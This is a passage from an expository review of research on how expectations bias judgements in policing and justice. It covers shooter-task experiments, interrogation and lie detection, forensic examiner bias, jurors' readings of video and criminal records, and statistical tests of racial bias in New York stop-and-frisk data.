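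Johnson and colleagues added a dispatcher's message to the shooter task and tested 102 students and 51 police officers. Before each man appeared, a line of text correctly stated his race and sex. Half the time it also described him as armed, and participants knew that this was usually but not always true. In fact, 75% of the men described as armed had a gun, compared with 25% of the others. Averaged over students and officers, the mistakes were as follows:

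| | Described as armed | Not described as armed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed, but the participant held fire | 15.9% | 22.0% |
| Unarmed, but the participant shot | 20.2% | 14.7% |

A false report therefore raised the risk to an unarmed man by more than a third. Even so, by the standard signal detection formula, participants moved their criterion less than a fifth as far as they should have to make as few mistakes as possible. If they had moved it the full distance, they would have failed to shoot only about 7% of the armed men described as armed, and their total mistakes after an "armed" message would have fallen from 17% to about 14%. But they would also have shot about 38% of the unarmed men wrongly described as armed. Relying on the message enough to minimise mistakes makes a false report more dangerous to the person it describes, so the best protection is a more accurate report or a higher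 threshold for shooting.

In a study published in 2020, the criminal-justice researcher Paul Taylor used a firearms simulator to test how information from a dispatcher affects officers' decisions to shoot. Officers answered a call about a man who then pulled out a phone. Those who had heard from the dispatcher that he seemed to have a gun were far more likely to shoot him. The man and his movements were the same for everyone, so the difference came from the dispatcher's label, which officers have good reason to trust.

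Johnson and colleagues also report that stating a man's race beforehand removed racial bias from players' decisions. Their first experiment could not establish this alone, because the plausible range for the effect of race on the rate included an effect as large as the one they found in students who received no message. A further experiment that compared players with and without messages supports the claim more directly. It is unclear why the message would help, but two seconds' notice may give people time to set a stereotype aside.

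A person's past behaviour can also create expectations. In a game designed by Buades-Rotger, Smeijers and colleagues (2023), participants faced two men, one of whom drew a gun 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before either man showed his hands, participants had to decide whether to shoot. The men swapped roles several times, so participants had to keep revising their expectations. They shot the more dangerous man more often. More aggressive participants formed stronger and less accurate expectations of hostility.

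### Expectations when the evidence is poor

An officer in a dark doorway sees less than a player looking at a bright screen, so he should rely more on what he already knows. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) varied the quality of the visual evidence. They showed 74 people 160 short animations of white dots on a black screen. In half of the animations, twelve dots moved like the joints of a person walking, and in the other half the same dots were scrambled. The researchers added between 24 and 192 extra dots to make the walker harder to see. They told some participants that 75% of the animations contained a walker and others that 25% did.

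People who expected more walkers reported more of them. The groups' criteria differed by about 0.8 standard deviations with the fewest extra dots and 1.55 with the most, although the increase was statistically significant only at the highest level. Sound reasoners who believed what they had been told would show the same pattern, because if they wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, halving their ability to tell walkers from scrambled dots should double the effect of the expectation on their criterion. The participants' mistake was to trust a false figure that they had little reason to doubt.

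Szymanek and colleagues point out that when the screen was most crowded, participants may have stopped relying on what they saw and answered according to the stated odds. Someone who can't tell what is on the screen but has heard that 75% of the animations contain a walker can say "yes" without seeing one. The researchers suggest adding a group that knows the true figure of 50%. They also found that the stated odds had no clear effect on the 26 people who had guessed the study's purpose by the halfway point. As the number of extra dots rose, participants in general became more inclined to answer "no".

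### Simulators and real shootings

A photograph of a man with a wallet leaves out nearly everything an officer would watch, such as whether the man is backing away or following instructions. Police simulators restore some of this with life-size video and a modified handgun. In 2016 Lois James and her colleagues reported that officers in such a simulator were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. This is the reverse of the usual result when participants respond by pressing buttons. The officers showed this pattern even though a separate test suggested that they associated Black people with weapons.

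James and her colleagues suggest that officers worry about the consequences of shooting a Black suspect. That worry could also affect officers on the street, but it could be stronger in a laboratory, where they know that researchers are recording every shot and may guess why. A simulator reproduces what officers see and do more realistically than a button-press task, but researchers are still watching them.

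The results of one simulator study are in dispute. *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, by Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, used staged scenes such as a traffic stop, by day and by night, with the suspect complying in one version and not in another. A 2025 Replication Index blog post, *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias in Use of Lethal Force*, argues that the study shows racial bias and treats the study as a case of selective reporting.

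Joseph Cesario, one of the researchers, doubts that the button-pressing results apply to real shootings. According to the notes to his podcast interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, he believes there is no widespread racial bias in police shootings, which he thinks depend on the criminal situations that officers face. He accepts that bias exists in other uses of force, such as tasers. Correll and colleagues see their experiments as a supplement to police records, in which race is hard to separate from neighbourhood and crime.

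Cesario makes a good case against using a difference of ten milliseconds, or even a few percentage points of error, in the shooter task to estimate how often police wrongly shoot Black people. Real officers rarely decide from a single still image, and most know something about the call. But his argument does not show that race is irrelevant to those shootings, because officers and dispatchers have usually made several judgements before anyone draws a gun. If race affects whom they consider suspicious enough to confront, Black people will face more of these dangerous situations even if officers then treat everyone alike. The shooter task cannot measure this effect because players do not choose whom they confront.

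## Experiments with investigators, forensic examiners and jurors

Unlike players of the shooter task, detectives choose whom to confront, often by deciding that a person who denies a crime is lying. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes how they make this decision under the Reid technique, the most influential method of questioning suspects in the United States. An investigator first asks 15 to 20 questions meant to provoke revealing behaviour, such as slouching or looking away. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, they start an interrogation, which opens with a flat assertion of guilt and is meant to produce a confession.

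### Deciding who is lying

Slouching is ambiguous because honest people do it too. Kassin and colleagues report that untrained people distinguish lies from truth with 54% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. If they are equally accurate about liars and honest people, they judge liars to be lying only 1.17 times as often as they judge honest people to be lying (54% divided by 46%). Their judgment that a suspect is lying should therefore raise a 50% chance of guilt only to 54%, which is weak grounds for starting an interrogation.

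In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) compared 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario with 40 students, half of whom had taken a short training course. Each person watched videotapes of eight suspects denying a crime, four of whom were lying. The investigators did no better than chance. They judged more suspects to be lying than the untrained students did, and were more confident. Investigators with more experience and more special training were more inclined to answer "lying" (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms) but were no more accurate (no better sensitivity).

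The researchers had told the investigators that between a quarter and three quarters of these suspects were lying, so the investigators could not justify this leaning by saying that many of the people they interview at work are guilty. A better objection is that the suspects had committed only mock crimes, so they had little to fear and may have shown fewer signs of lying than real suspects would.

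Across 16 studies with 2,847 trainees, training improved accuracy at detecting lies by a medium amount on average, and the benefit depended on what the course taught. The Reid course may teach the wrong signs. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recount an earlier experiment in which students who learned its approach were less accurate and more confident than untrained students.

### Questions that change the answers

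In a British study of 1,067 police interviews, officers were certain of the suspect's guilt beforehand in 73% of cases. Many of them were presumably right. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, examined how such a belief affects the interview. They had 52 students question 52 others, over headphones, about a theft of $100. Half the suspects had taken the money on the researchers' instructions, and the rest had done something similar but innocent. The researchers led half the interviewers to believe that most suspects were guilty, and the other half to believe that most were innocent.

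Interviewers who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession. They also judged more suspects guilty afterwards, an increase of 23% according to Kassin's 2005 review. That increase is not in itself an error, because anyone told that most suspects are guilty should start out more suspicious. It is more troubling that 78 other students, who listened to recordings without knowing what the interviewers had been told, thought suspects sounded more defensive when the interviewer expected guilt. These students also judged those suspects somewhat more likely to be guilty.

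Here the interviewer's expectation altered the suspect's conduct, which then misled people who had never shared the expectation. Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation. It was impossible in Duncan's experiment, because the viewers' expectations could not alter the shove. A second opinion is a poor safeguard against it, because the suspect on the tape really sounds defensive. Suppose that 70% of guilty suspects sound defensive under either style of questioning, while innocent suspects do so 30% of the time under neutral questions and 60% of the time under accusation. Sounding defensive then has a likelihood ratio for guilt of 2.3 in a neutral interview but only 1.2 in an accusatory one. A listener who ignores the questions will treat defensiveness in an accusatory interview as stronger evidence of guilt than it is.

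Interviewers pressed hardest when they expected guilt and the suspect was innocent, even though listeners found the innocent suspects' denials more plausible. Kassin thinks the interviewers mistook plausible denials for a guilty person's resistance, much as Rabin and Schrag's observer misreads contrary signals. But only 13 pairs of students met under those conditions, and the researchers had not predicted the result.

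In *Role of Confirmation Bias in Suspect Interviews*, Hill, Memon and McGeorge (2008) separated the effect of the questions from that of the person asking them. They led some participants to expect guilt or innocence and had them write questions, then had an assistant put a selection of these to new suspects by telephone. Listeners thought that the suspects who were asked guilt-presumptive questions sounded more nervous, defensive and guilty. Among those suspects, the innocent ones came across as guiltier than the guilty ones.

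The effect may be limited to how suspects sound. In *I think you did it!*, Portnoy, Hope and colleagues accused 90 innocent people of stealing a wallet from a room where they had been doing office tasks. An interviewer implied that she thought them guilty, that she thought them innocent, or that she had no opinion. Participants noticed the difference, but their alibis were about equally accurate and contained similar numbers of correct details in all three groups. A sample of 90 is too small to reveal a modest effect, and the interviewer stayed silent while people gave their alibis, so they never faced a string of hostile questions.

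A presumption of guilt also affects the questions police officers ask. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018) gave 60 Swedish officers twelve ambiguous cases, such as a couple's conflicting accounts of a quarrel, and had them write six questions for each suspect. Independent raters scored the questions from 1 (presumes innocence) to 7 (presumes guilt). The average was 5.2 for suspects the police had apprehended and 4.4 for those they had not, a large effect (r = .59). The gap was widest when officers had made the decision themselves, but it remained when the researchers told them that a colleague or a prosecutor had made it. The facts of the case were the same either way, so these officers were treating someone else's decision as further evidence.

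When the officers instead picked six questions from a list of twelve, half of them neutral, the gap disappeared. They chose about two guilt-presumptive questions whether or not the suspect had been in custody. Lidén and colleagues suggest that officers who don't have to invent questions have more attention left to notice loaded ones. Skill may work in a similar way. Powell, Hughes-Scholes and Sharman (2012), in *Skill in interviewing reduces confirmation bias*, gave some interviewers biasing information about an event, and only the poor interviewers then asked more leading questions. Good questions don't remove an interviewer's prior expectations, however. Pompedda (2022), *Confirmation bias in simulated CSA interviews*, analysed 2,084 practice interviews with computer-generated children and found that people who assumed beforehand that abuse had occurred were more likely to conclude that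 it had.

Outside the laboratory, an investigator's mistaken suspicion can lead to a confession that looks like the best possible proof of guilt. US police may lawfully lie to a suspect about the evidence. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which students were accused of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. None had pressed it, but 48% signed a confession, and 94% did so when a false witness said she had seen them press it. Of more than 3,600 people in the US registry of exonerations, 13% had confessed, although nobody knows how many false confessions never come to light.

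Something similar may happen in traffic stops. Kassin and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of body-camera recordings in which researchers could predict from the first 45 words whether a stop would escalate. In stops that escalated, officers were more likely to begin with a command and less likely to say why they had stopped the driver. Black men who heard such openings expected worse outcomes and worried about force. The recordings cannot show that the opening caused the escalation, since an officer may give orders because of something the driver has already done, though few drivers can have done much within the first 45 words.

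### Fingerprints and DNA

A suspect may become defensive under questioning, but a fingerprint does not change, so an expectation can affect only the examiner. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious FBI mistake, which had linked an Oregon lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three experts now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer.

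This result is striking, but it comes from five people, with no comparison group. A second experiment that year showed that experts sometimes contradict themselves without any prompting. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs. They changed 4 of 24 decisions when given a detail, such as a confession, that pointed against their earlier decision, and 2 of 24 when given no such detail. A difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance.

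In 2011 Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian sent 17 analysts a mixed DNA sample from a gang rape. The original analysts, who knew that another man had implicated the suspect, had concluded that the suspect could be a contributor. Of the 17 analysts, who did not have that information, 12 excluded him, four found the sample inconclusive and one agreed with the original finding. The study had no comparison group that received the case details, so the laboratories' different rules for reading mixtures might explain the disagreement. The wider literature is more persuasive. In 2019 Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reviewed 29 experiments on forensic bias, and information about the suspect or the crime had affected examiners' conclusions in 9 of the 11 experiments that tested its effect.

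Kassin and colleagues recommend that police keep confessions from forensic examiners. One could argue that examiners should use a confession because it is evidence of guilt, but the jury will hear about it too. If the confession has led an examiner to call a doubtful fingerprint a match, the jury counts the confession twice, and each witness can honestly say that the other's evidence agrees with their own.

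Dror and others proposed a fuller procedure in 2015, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner records the features of the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample, and receives only the case information the work requires. The examiner can revise that record later, within limits, but must document any changes. The order matters because seeing the suspect's print can influence which features the examiner looks for in the trace. In an FBI-supported study published the same year, examiners who declared a match had changed the features they marked on the crime-scene print about 90% of the time after seeing the comparison print.

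Researchers have tested sequential unmasking much less than the problem it addresses. Esponda and colleagues' experiment with dots supports the principle, because seeing the evidence before learning the group removed the distortion once people had some practice, but the participants were not examiners. In a small study from 1987, students trained to compare hairs made mistakes in about 30% of cases when they received one suspect's hair and an account of the crime, and in about 4% when the suspect's hair came in a line-up with others. Line-ups are a different safeguard from sequential unmasking, but the two can be used together. There is still little evidence about how many false matches sequential unmasking prevents in working laboratories, or how many correct matches it causes examiners to miss.

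### What people see on film

Viewers' loyalties can affect what they see on film, which matters when jurors watch footage of an act themselves instead of relying on an investigator or examiner. In 1951 Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football that left Princeton's star with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. The psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students and asked them to note every infraction. Princeton students saw Dartmouth's team commit 9.8 on average, while Dartmouth students saw 4.3. The two groups largely agreed about Princeton's team, with Princeton students seeing 4.2 infractions on average and Dartmouth students 4.4.

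Hastorf and Cantril could not assign students to colleges at random, and each campus had spent weeks hearing its own version of the game. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) avoided these problems by using the same film and varying how they described it. They asked 202 American adults to act as jurors in a case about whether police had been right to break up a demonstration. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic opposing abortion, and the others believed they were outside a military recruitment centre opposing the ban on openly gay soldiers. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the researchers found no stock footage that would pass for both, so they edited their film from 90 minutes of footage of a 2009 protest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, against an anti-gay church.

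The researchers also measured people's outlooks. These are the shares, in two opposed groups, who said that the protesters had blocked people from entering the building:

| | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| People who favour traditional authority and community | 39% | 74% |
| People who favour equality and individual choice | 76% | 45% |

Each shift is between 0.8 and 0.9 of a standard deviation, about half the gap in Duncan's experiment. The sample included two other groups, so each percentage is based on roughly 25 people and could be quite inaccurate. A shared base rate cannot explain the pattern. If anti-abortion protesters really do block doors more often, both groups should have shifted in the same direction, but they shifted in opposite directions.

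Kahan and colleagues attribute this to motivated cognition, the tendency to see facts in a way that suits one's values. But their design does not rule out that people on each side believed, from the news they follow, that the other side's protesters are the aggressive ones, and applied that belief to an unclear film. Officers Adams and Baker disagreed about a nervous glance in the same way. Here too, a researcher could test this explanation by asking people about their beliefs before showing them the film.

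Belonging to the same social group as protesters may affect observers' judgements less than supporting their cause. In three preregistered experiments reported by Reimer (2025), 2,776 people judged how acceptable various protest actions were. They did not consistently favour protesters of their own class, race or gender. However, they did not have to work out from a film what the protesters had done.

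In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court relied on a police video to end a lawsuit by Victor Harris, a speeding driver who was paralysed when a Georgia deputy rammed his car as he fled. Eight of the nine justices held that no reasonable juror who watched the video could deny that Harris's driving had endangered the public, and the Court put the video on its website. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed it to 1,350 Americans. About three quarters thought the deputy was justified in using deadly force. Black viewers, poorer viewers, liberals and Democrats were more likely to side with Harris.

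Every viewer saw the same film with the same label, so the label can't explain their differing judgements. The survey can't show which viewers were mistaken, but it does undermine the Court's claim that the video left nothing for reasonable people to dispute. Viewers could agree on the car's speed and still disagree about how much danger it posed or whether the police should have given up the chase.

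Playback speed can also change how viewers judge intent. In 2016 Eugene Caruso and two colleagues reported four experiments in which 1,610 people watched real footage of a fatal shooting during a robbery or of violent tackles in football. People who saw an act in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt that the actor had had more time to think. The effect persisted even when viewers knew how many seconds had really passed. When the researchers simulated juries from the answers about the shooting, 150 in 1,000 slow-motion juries began unanimous for first-degree murder, compared with 39 in 1,000 at normal speed. A modest change in individual opinion can produce this fourfold increase, because twelve independent jurors would all agree about that often if the share of people favouring the verdict rose from 76% to about 85%. In further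 experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Camera position also affected judgements of intent in eight experiments published in 2019, with 2,119 participants. People who watched an incident through an officer's body camera judged the officer's actions less intentional than people who watched it through a dashboard camera. A body camera shows what the officer faced but little of what the officer did. Courts that want jurors to judge an officer's intentions would do better to show them both views when both exist.

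### Previous convictions

A defendant's criminal record gives jurors individuating information, which often helps predict behaviour. A man with three convictions for burglary is more likely to commit a burglary than a man with none. But US courts generally forbid prosecutors to use a record to argue that the defendant is the kind of person who would have committed the crime. Justice Robert Jackson explained in 1948 that such evidence is relevant but "is said to weigh too much with the jury".

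A defendant's record can weigh too much if a juror counts it twice. Suppose a juror reasons that the police don't charge people for nothing, and puts the chance of guilt at 50%. She then hears about the defendant's past burglaries, thinks they make him ten times as likely to be the culprit, and arrives at 91%. If the police looked for their suspect among convicted burglars, his record is part of the reason he is in court, so it already accounts for some of her 50%. Teachers can make the same mistake about a pupil with a reputation, whom they watch more closely than the rest of the class.

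A criminal record can also lower the level of certainty a juror requires to convict. The juror may be no surer that the defendant is guilty, but may worry less about convicting him wrongly because they think he has escaped punishment for other crimes or will probably commit more. Such a juror hasn't misjudged the probability of guilt, but this reasoning is legally objectionable because a trial is supposed to decide whether the defendant committed the crime charged.

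In 1985 the psychologists Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks had 160 adults read a summary of a trial for car theft or murder. Of those who heard of no earlier conviction, 42.5% found the defendant guilty. The figure was 52.5% if he had a conviction for a different sort of crime, 60% if it was for perjury and 75% if it was for the same crime. US law lets prosecutors mention some convictions when a defendant testifies, to cast doubt on his honesty, and the participants were told to use the record only for that purpose. If they had obeyed, perjury should have counted most. Their ratings of the defendant's honesty hardly varied with his record, so they apparently used it to judge whether he had committed the crime, or how much it would matter if they convicted him wrongly.

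Real juries hear far more evidence than fits in a summary. In 2009, Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans examined more than 300 criminal trials in four large US counties. They found that learning of a defendant's criminal record made little difference when the other evidence was strong, but was associated with more convictions when it was weak. Labels similarly matter most when an act is ambiguous. The study was observational, so defendants whose records came out may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if a record leads juries to convict in doubtful cases where they would otherwise acquit.

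The restriction also disadvantages the people it protects. In the same trials, 60% of defendants without a record testified, compared with 45% of those with one, and juries rarely learned of a record unless the defendant testified. Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen, who think the danger of such evidence is exaggerated, argued in 2011 that jurors draw their own conclusions from a defendant's silence. A juror who guesses that the defendant has a record may imagine a worse one than the real one. When jurors will hear about a record, a court can at least make them consider the evidence about the crime first, as a forensic examiner does under sequential unmasking. Some courts already do this when an earlier conviction is part of the charge, disclosing it only after the jury has decided what the defendant did.

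## Records of police stops and passenger screening

Police forms record millions of real suspicions, far more than an experiment could. When New York officers stopped a pedestrian on suspicion of a crime, they had to fill in a form called the UF-250. They recorded the time and place, the person's race, sex, age and build, the suspected crime, how long they had watched the person, and whether they frisked or arrested them or found a weapon. They also ticked boxes to give their reasons. Some were fairly specific, such as "suspicious bulge", but "furtive movements" and "high crime area" could apply to almost anyone on some streets.

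Officers filled in the form after the stop, when they already knew the outcome. An officer who has just found a knife may remember the bulge in a jacket more clearly than one who found a phone. Officers did not fill in a form for people they watched and decided to leave alone, and some officers did not fill one in after a stop.

### Reasons that officers learn to give

In 2003 the city settled a lawsuit by agreeing to replace officers' written explanations for stops with a standard list of reasons, each with a box to tick. Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller examined how officers used that list in 4.7 million stops from 2004 to 2012. The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops with five or more reasons rose from 16.5% to 29.5%. Officers ticked a box for furtive or evasive behaviour in about 40% of stops in 2004 and more than 60% in 2011. In about three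 quarters of stops they ticked at least one box about crime in the area.

Fagan and Geller think that officers had learned scripts, stock explanations that colleagues share and that supervisors and courts accept. Better training could also have led officers to tick more boxes, but then the boxes should have been more informative about why stops happened. Fagan and Geller tested this by predicting how many stops of each kind a precinct would make in each quarter. For five of seven kinds of suspected crime, adding the officers' reasons raised the explained share of variation by ten percentage points or less. The reasons improved predictions much more for drug stops, but mainly because of the "drug transaction" box, which just restates the suspicion. A test of precinct totals cannot show whether any particular officer's reason was true, but it suggests that the boxes contained little information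 about the individual people stopped.

"High crime area" is a prior expectation about a place that can be checked against crime figures. *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (Grunwald and Fagan, 2019) did this for more than two million police stops in New York City from 2007 to 2012. Officers ticked the "high crime area" box on the stop form in 57% of stops. They ticked it at least 30% of the time in 98% of the city's census block groups, which average about a twentieth of a square mile. The best statistical model based on actual crime rates explained 1% of the variation in whether officers ticked the box, so knowing the local crime rate would typically change a prediction by only about five percentage points.

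Residents' race predicted the label better than crime did. The chance of a tick rose more from an area with almost no Black residents to one with only Black residents than from the city's safest area to its most dangerous. The same officer in the same area was also more likely to tick the box for a suspect who was young, Black and male. After allowing for where officers worked, about a quarter of them ticked the box in only 25% of their stops, while another 40% did so in more than 75%.

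Officers make most of their stops in fairly dangerous places, so crime rates may vary too little among the stops to predict much, but that would not explain why officers also used the label so often in the safest areas. Fagan had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Floyd v. City of New York*, the lawsuit over these stops, which is a reason to check the analysis but not to dismiss it. A more serious limitation is that a form completed afterwards may not record what the officer was thinking. Grunwald and Fagan accept this, and suggest treating the boxes mainly as the reasons an officer would give in court. When officers cited a high-crime area, they were less likely to find a weapon or make an arrest than in stops with otherwise similar reasons. Some may have added the label when they had little else to justify the stop.

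### How likely each stop was to find a weapon

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, estimated how strong the grounds were for each stop. Of the 2.9 million stops that New York police recorded from 2008 to 2012, they selected about 760,000 in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. Success was easy to define for these stops, because the officer either found a weapon or did not. Arrests are a poorer measure, since an officer biased against a group may also arrest its members too readily.

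Researchers fitted a statistical model to about 300,000 stops for suspected weapon possession from 2009 and 2010. The model used information an officer could have had before the stop, including the person's appearance, the time, the type of place, the reasons the officer ticked for the stop, and how often nearby stops had found weapons the year before. The researchers then used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. Given one stop that had found a weapon and one that had not, the model gave the first a higher chance 83% of the time. Its estimated percentages were also accurate. For example, about 5% of the stops with an estimated 5% chance turned up a weapon.

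The overall hit rate was 3%. In 43% of the stops, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1%, and in 19% it was below half of 1%. Most of the weapons were knives. The results differed sharply by race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all weapon stops | 61% | 30% | 4% |
| Stops that found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Stops with less than a 1% chance of finding one | 49% | 34% | 19% |

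Officers with a hit rate of 1% may still be choosing people more accurately than at random. If one pedestrian in 1,000 carries an illegal weapon, grounds for suspicion that raise the chance to one in 100 are real evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of about ten. An officer who acts on them will still be wrong 99 times out of 100. Goel and colleagues leave the courts to decide whether a 1% chance is enough for "reasonable suspicion".

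Where the stops took place explains much of the racial gap in hit rates. Hit rates ranged from less than 1% in some public housing to more than 30% on public transport in certain precincts. Suppose that officers find weapons on 1% of the people they stop in a housing project and 15% of those they stop in a subway station, whatever their race. If 90% of the Black people and 30% of the white people they stop are in the housing project, the overall hit rates will be 2.4% for Black people and 10.8% for white people. The gap between these invented rates is close to the city's, even though officers in the example treat people in the same place alike.

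In the real data, the hit rate across the whole city was 4.5 times as high for white people as for Black people. Within the same precinct and type of place, it was still twice as high on average. Goel and colleagues then changed the person's race to white in the model for each stop of a Black person, keeping everything else the same. The estimated hit rate rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. They conclude that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence than white people in similar circumstances.

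Where a stop took place could affect the chance of finding a weapon more than the person's race did. Officers found weapons on 1% of the Black people they stopped in public housing. By the model's estimate, the figure would have been 1.3% if those people had been white, and 2% if officers had stopped the same Black people on the street in the same precinct. A policy of stopping people in public housing on little evidence can therefore affect Black residents more than white ones, even if no officer considers race.

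Goel and colleagues could not tell why officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence. Officers may have overestimated how often Black people carry weapons, or found an object suspicious when a Black man held it but not when a white man did. Or they may have judged the chance of finding a weapon correctly and applied a lower threshold for stopping Black people.

The model also showed how many stops the police could have avoided. The 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance of finding a weapon accounted for half of all the weapons found, which implies a hit rate of about 25%, compared with 1.6% for the rest. The police could have found 90% of the weapons with 58% of the stops. Black people made up 61% of those stopped, but only 44% of those in the tenth of stops with the highest estimated chance.

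Officers could not run such a model on the street, so Goel and colleagues reduced it to a points system. A suspicious object counts for three points, while a suspicious bulge and the sights and sounds of a crime count for one each. The officer makes the stop if the total reaches a threshold set for the area. This rule would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops. "Furtive movements" earn no points. *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data* (Goel, Perelman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the police later removed that box from the form.

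These gains are probably somewhat overstated. If officers ticked "suspicious object" more readily after finding a knife, the box would look like a better predictor than it was. The model also applies only to people officers had already chosen to stop, so an officer could use it to drop a planned stop but not to pick someone out of a crowd. Officers may also have noticed something important that the form left out. Goel and colleagues reply that the police designed the form to record what mattered, and that the law requires officers to be able to state their reasons.

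Police might also value unsuccessful stops because they discourage people from carrying weapons. That could justify the policy as a whole, but it would not make the people stopped any more suspicious. US law generally forbids random searches of pedestrians, even if they would deter crime.

### What a gap in hit rates can prove

Economists call the comparison of hit rates an outcome test, an idea associated with Gary Becker. An officer who searches one group on weaker evidence should find something less often on the members of that group who barely seem worth searching. But records usually give only the average hit rate for everyone searched. Simoiu and colleagues used invented drivers to show that this average can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard of evidence to all of them.

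Adjusting for place and time does not solve this problem, because Goel and colleagues were still comparing averages. Their rates of 3.8% for white people and 2.5% for Black people suggest, but do not prove, that police applied a lower threshold to Black people. A few of the white people stopped might, for example, have been very obviously armed, which would raise the average for white people even if the threshold were the same for both groups.

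In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd proposed getting round the problem by treating searches as a game in which drivers respond to the police. If drivers of a certain type carried drugs more often than others, officers would concentrate on them until carrying drugs became too risky. Eventually, unless officers were prejudiced, every type of driver whom the police sometimes search would carry drugs equally often. The average rate at which searches found drugs would therefore reveal the officers' threshold for searching. On a Maryland highway, about a third of searches found drugs whether the driver was Black or white, and they found no evidence of prejudice against Black drivers.

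That conclusion depends on the assumption that drivers know their chances of being searched and adjust to them. The threshold test of Simoiu and colleagues does not need this assumption. It uses two known figures for each racial group in each police department: the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that found something. Many combinations of threshold and risk could produce the same two figures, so the test assumes that risk follows a curve of a certain shape and that the differences in risk between groups follow a similar pattern across departments. It then finds the thresholds that best fit the figures from all the departments together.

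In North Carolina, searches of Black and white drivers had similar hit rates, around 30%, but the threshold test estimated a search threshold of about 7% for Black drivers and 15% for white drivers. An outcome test would have missed most of that difference. In 2018 Emma Pierson, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel applied a faster version of the threshold test to stops of New York pedestrians and again found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic people. The test can give wrong results if its assumptions about risk are mistaken, so it is best used alongside other methods.

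Some studies that found little or no bias tested only for differences between officers. Greg Ridgeway and John MacDonald compared nearly 3,000 New York officers with colleagues who worked in similar places and at similar times, and found only 15 who stopped an unusually high number of Black and Hispanic people. This method cannot detect a bias that all the officers share. Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang compared Florida officers of different races and found no evidence that some were more prejudiced than others. Their test would also have missed prejudice that officers of all races shared equally.

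Another method compares stops in daylight with stops after dark instead of using hit rates. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if race affects whom they stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Ridgeway found hardly any difference in Oakland. In 2020, Pierson and colleagues applied the method to a much larger collection of traffic stops from across the country and found that Black drivers did make up a larger share in daylight. Both results may be right, since police in different places may behave differently. Decisions made after the stop may also show bias where the stop itself does not. In Oakland, Black drivers were less likely than white drivers to be released within ten minutes.

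The result can also depend on which finds count as a success. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, collected records of more than eight million stops in 16 large US cities from 2019 to 2023. These are the shares of pedestrian frisks in 2023 that found a gun, or anything illegal at all:

| | Gun: Black | Gun: white | Anything illegal: Black | Anything illegal: white |
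|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 10% | 3% | 25% | 21% |
| Washington | 10% | 5% | 19% | 17% |
| Los Angeles | 8% | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| Oakland | 8% | 3% | 35% | 47% |

In Oakland, a simple outcome test based on guns would suggest that officers needed stronger grounds to frisk Black people, while a test based on all illegal items found would suggest the opposite. Guns are the better measure for a frisk because US law allows officers to pat someone down only if they suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. New York's gun figures also point the opposite way from its weapon figures for 2011 and 2012. The two sets are compatible because the weapon figures were shares of stops rather than frisks, and most of the weapons were knives.

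Police can have a high hit rate and still frisk many innocent people. In New York in 2023, officers frisked Black residents about 26 times as often as white residents, relative to the size of each group. Black residents were also about 24 times as likely as white residents to be frisked without a gun being found. An outcome test does not measure this difference because it uses only the share of frisks that succeeded.

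### When officers had to write out their reasons

On 5 March 2013, shortly before the *Floyd* trial, New York's chief of patrol ordered officers to give their supervisors a written account of why they had made each stop. Officers were already supposed to keep such notes, but did not have to submit them with the stop form. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo used the sudden change to test whether scrutiny affects whom officers stop. The share of stops for suspected weapons that found one had stayed near 3.5% for years. On the day of the order it rose by between one and five percentage points, depending on the method.

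The hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops but found about the same number of weapons. Weapon stops fell by about 108 a day in a comparison of the hundred days before and after the order. If officers had dropped stops at random, they would have found nearly four fewer weapons a day. The estimated change was instead a rise of 0.4 weapons a day, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way. Stops had also fallen sharply in 2012, but the hit rate did not improve then.

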